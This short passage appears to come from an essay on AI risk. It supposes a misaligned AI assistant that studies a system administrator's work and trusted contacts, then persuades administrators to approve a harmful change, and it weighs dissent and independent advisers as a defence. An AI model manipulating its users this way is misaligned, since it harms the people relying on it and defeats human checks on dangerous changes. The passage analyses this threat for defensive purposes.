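The number of users matters less if the AI needs someone with unusual access, such as the administrator of an important computer system. Perhaps only a handful of people would be suitable, but some of them probably consult an AI assistant at work every day. A misaligned assistant could learn what they do and whom they trust without approaching anyone else.

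The review recommends involving several people in decisions like theirs and having someone argue the other side. In the conformity experiments it cites, people gave a wrong answer about 33% of the time when everyone else in the group did, but only 5–10% of the time when one other person dissented. If an AI had an independent 5% chance of persuading each of two administrators to approve a harmful change, it would have a 1 in 400 chance of persuading both. The protection would be much weaker if both asked the same assistant for advice.
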